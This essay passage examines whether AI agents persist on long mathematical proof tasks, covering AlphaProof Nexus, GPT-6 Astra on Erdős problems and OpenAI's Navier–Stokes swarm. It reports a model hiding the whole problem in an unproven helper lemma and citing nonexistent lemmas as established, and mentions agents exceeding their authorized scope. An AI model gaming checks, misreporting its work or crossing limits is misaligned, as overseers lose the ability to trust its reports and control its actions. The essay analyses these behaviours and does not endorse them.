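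The agents also have a proof to follow. They may struggle with it for days, but they know it leads to the theorem. The battery team can't know whether its preferred chemistry will ever work. Its agents would have to judge when an approach was hopeless, because never abandoning one would be as useless as giving up too easily.

Lean accepts or rejects each lemma within minutes, and each accepted lemma on the published route brings the proof closer to completion. Early results in battery research are less conclusive, because a cell that survives 50 charges may still fail at 500. Without a checker, an agent has to track its own progress, and if it overestimates that progress, the error will distort its later work.

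Mistakes in Lean are also reversible, since an agent can restore an earlier version of a file. Laboratory work includes steps that can't be undone, such as mixing chemicals or sending an order to a supplier, so persistence there would include waiting, sometimes for days, for someone to approve the next step.

A persistent prover can mostly just try again after a failure, because a failed proof attempt uses only computing time. A failed battery test uses up materials, time on shared equipment and the funder's patience, so the agent would have to choose which attempts were worth making.

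Open problems in mathematics are a good next test because they have no known proof, while the other conditions stay largely the same. Lean is less helpful on these problems, though. It can confirm that a new lemma is true, but nobody knows whether the lemma leads to the theorem.

### Thousands of short episodes

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus searches for Lean proofs of open conjectures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection. It resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

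People supplied the formal statements of the Erdős problems, and experts rechecked each statement after the system had solved it. No one guided the search. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked in episodes, editing an unfinished proof and reading Lean's errors. If a `sorry` remained at the end of an episode, the model added a comment on what it had learned, and the file became the starting point for another episode. The search stopped if 3,000 episodes passed without a proof.

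Lean checks only whether a proof is complete, so it can't rank unfinished ones. The developers had a cheaper model compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. New episodes drew on the better-rated files in a shared pool.

An episode on Erdős problem 125 shows the model planning. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any point. The sums leave gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. Below those values, the largest members of *A* and *B* are 121 and 85, which sum to 206. The next member of either set is 243, so no number from 207 to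 242 is a sum.

The model could call on AlphaProof to prove single lemmas, but AlphaProof had failed on the key one. The model judged that lemma "too monolithic" and split it into two claims, one that near-coincidences exist at arbitrarily fine precision and one about the gaps they create. AlphaProof then proved everything, and the answer to the problem is no. A year earlier, a person at Math, Inc. would have had to make that split for Gauss. But the episode contains only about twenty minutes of recorded thinking and tool use.

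The failures show more clearly what a missing proof does. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated files from a sample of unsolved problems, and often found that the model had moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma. With Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, the trick would look like this:

```lean
lemma key_step : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
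    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n :=
  key_step n h he
```

The model's proof of the theorem leaves the entire problem unsolved. Telling the model not to write proofs like this did not stop it. In other files, it relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that did not exist. An agent working from a textbook is much less likely to make these mistakes, because the textbook shows what each lemma should contain.

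Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried a simpler design on the nine solved problems. They made 100 separate attempts at each, with nothing shared between agents, and again solved all nine. The pooled design was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Since separate attempts could replace the pool, the successes are weak evidence of a sustained effort by anything larger than one agent's chain of episodes.

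The headline figures also need careful reading. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that the nine statements belong to seven problems. The system unambiguously resolved four of these and settled a fifth after some interpretation of the word "density", while two remain open. The OEIS conjectures were easier targets. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), Gemini selected them partly as good candidates for automatic proof, and most have probably received little attention from mathematicians.

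### One agent with a budget

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, set up a cleaner test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems, requiring that a solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance and at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, delegate to subagents, and keep notes and a to-do list.

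A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, after 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's actual budget was larger than planned because the software charged it at an older model's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterwards but note that the model had paced its work by the wrong figure. This pacing is a modest sign of planning over the whole run.

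They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. These brought the total to five of the 68, for over $220,000.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Working time of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

The 84-hour run was on a question that Erdős raised in 1931 about sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, but so does the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best known construction, it was about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, because the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction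 of 2ⁿ for large enough *n*.

These runs are the best evidence so far of one system working for days on a problem without a plan to follow. Astra's work on Problem 74, which concerns how many colours certain infinite graphs need, also comes close to meeting Soares's definition of wanting an outcome. Astra disproved the conjecture in all six attempts, and Bloom's first impression is that the disproofs contain three distinct arguments. However, all six attempts began from the same task, and 172 attempts on 56 harder conjectures produced nothing.

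Some of the persistence also came from the software, which kept the agent running until Lean accepted a proof or the agent reached a limit. The 66 unsuccessful attempts in the main test therefore don't show that Astra refused to give up. We also can't tell from the hours and costs whether Astra pursued one idea for 84 hours or discarded a dozen and started again from the statement.

### The Navier–Stokes swarm

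OpenAI's largest effort involved far more computing and far more steering. Its target, the Navier–Stokes problem, is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The result is that when a smooth outside force pushes a fluid at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The rumours were mistaken, but they gave the researchers reason to expect that a search might succeed, which is part of what a known proof provides.

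OpenAI set separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth. Other groups tried easier problems, and about 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other prize problems, and gave them the new result. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce a Lean proof.

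People decided to concentrate on one problem and then to share ideas across groups, and these decisions kept the project moving towards completion. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the result to "mathematicians at OpenAI". The company also replaced the model partway through with a further-trained version, so no single model worked towards the goal for the full 88 hours.

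Individual agents may still have worked for a long time. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the Fermat run. That is about 13 million per agent if the same 10,000 agents ran throughout, but OpenAI doesn't report how long any one agent ran. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), a software developer, calculated on his blog that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

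His post also describes a slower effort on related equations. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked for almost a year, with heavy use of Claude and Codex, before a breakthrough in mid-August. The two mathematicians kept the work going over that time.

The Navier–Stokes result is probably correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page paper but could learn very little from it. A month after OpenAI published the proof, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the swarm solved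 the problem without converging on one argument, which would be odd if a single mind had been following a plan.

### Three hours per result

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt.

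Dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give a success rate, because one group can cover several problems and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Nobody outside the company had verified the collection when it appeared, though many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

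OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing used on each problem, although its own advisory group of mathematicians had asked laboratories to publish both. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating claims about a single agent and a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

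If the claims hold up, they make long runs less interesting as evidence of persistence. A model that can settle an open question in an afternoon doesn't need to hold a goal for a week, so the difficulty of a result is weak evidence of how long a model had to pursue it. At the other extreme, OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory behind particle physics. A committee of physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced, so outsiders can't yet check the mathematics.

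### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's announcement about Fermat contrasts that project with "recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced novel mathematics". It doesn't identify the work or what was proved, and it mentions neither OpenAI nor Alpöge, who have both published claims about the hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeta function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. OpenAI's October release includes a weaker claim, that none of them has a real part above 7/8. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists this claim among the exceptions to the fixed procedure that produced most of the results, and adds that people edited the write-up to make it more readable. No one had confirmed the claim at the time.

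In November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which volunteers checked. The full hypothesis implies OpenAI's weaker statement, but the proof doesn't show that the October argument was sound. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together for about six weeks, but Alpöge could have carried the aim from one session to the next himself.

| Work | Problems tried | Reported successes | Time or budget | Human role | Form of the work |
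|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 statements | 9 | Up to 3,000 episodes | Statements and checks | Many agents sharing unfinished proofs |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 492 | 44 | – | Review of statements | Same system |
| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra | 68 | 2 | $300 or 72 hours each | Choice of problems | One agent per attempt, able to use subagents |
| Navier–Stokes | One of several prize problems | 1 | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | Steering throughout | About 10,000 agents |
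| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups, largely unverified | About 3 hours of computing per result | Prompts | Mostly one agent and one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | – | 1 | About 6 weeks | A mathematician working with Claude | Not clear |

Only the FrontierMath runs show one system working on one problem for days without human intervention. Most of the other successes came from short attempts, large groups, or people and models working together.

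### Would persistence carry over to other work?

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument about training implies that persistence in formalization would extend to problems with no proof to follow. It is easy to reward a model for solving problems with checkable answers. If that reward strengthens a habit of refusing to give up, the habit would not be specific to Lean, and the model could bring it to work in a business or a laboratory.

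The systems that do this work are also increasingly general. On its own, the specialized AlphaProof could not solve any of the nine Erdős problems, while Gemini in a simple loop solved all of them. The Fermat run also used a general-purpose model. Such models carry whatever dispositions they have into other tasks, and in the simulated trading experiments, newer models kept to a stated goal without a proof checker. Anthropic adds that when Claude works on new results, it seems to write partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it would write a numerical simulation. An agent that builds its own checks could recreate some of the favourable conditions of formalization in other work.

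Laboratories also reported in 2026 that long-running agents had exceeded their authorized scope. These reports bear on persistence because an agent that crosses a limit to finish its task is treating the limit as an obstacle, as Soares predicts. They are weak evidence about proof work, where the agent has a fixed statement to prove, often works in a sealed workspace, and can't make a false lemma true by breaking a rule.

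The opposing view is that the persistence depends on the checker and ends with the assigned task. Eric Drexler gave an early general version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described advanced AI as a set of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. Together they could complete very large projects, including developing better AI, without any of them pursuing a goal beyond its own task. LeanMarathon fits this description closely, and the Fermat run fits it fairly well.

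Zhang and colleagues argue that goal drift and getting lost among subproblems are fairly mild problems when a textbook supplies the structure of the proof, but become central when agents must discover it. LeanMarathon divides the work into many short runs, which it wouldn't need to do if the agents' persistence were robust.

AlphaProof Nexus's failures also suggest that persistence depends on the checker. A model that hides the whole problem in a helper lemma has in effect stopped working on it, and the software starts another episode only because a `sorry` remains. In a field with no checker, the same file might have been submitted as a finished answer. Better models may outgrow this habit, and Astra's long runs are some reason to expect improvement, though Astra also had Lean to reject every incomplete or incorrect proof.

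On current evidence, the second view explains more of what kept these runs going. It has less support on what would happen after the assigned task, because the FrontierMath runs ended as soon as Lean accepted a proof or the budget ran out. Epoch could test this cheaply. Astra's least expensive disproof of problem 74 cost $47, so an agent with a $300 budget would have had about $250 left. The software could leave the agent running after the proof passed, with no new instruction, and record whether it stopped, tidied its files, or looked for another problem.
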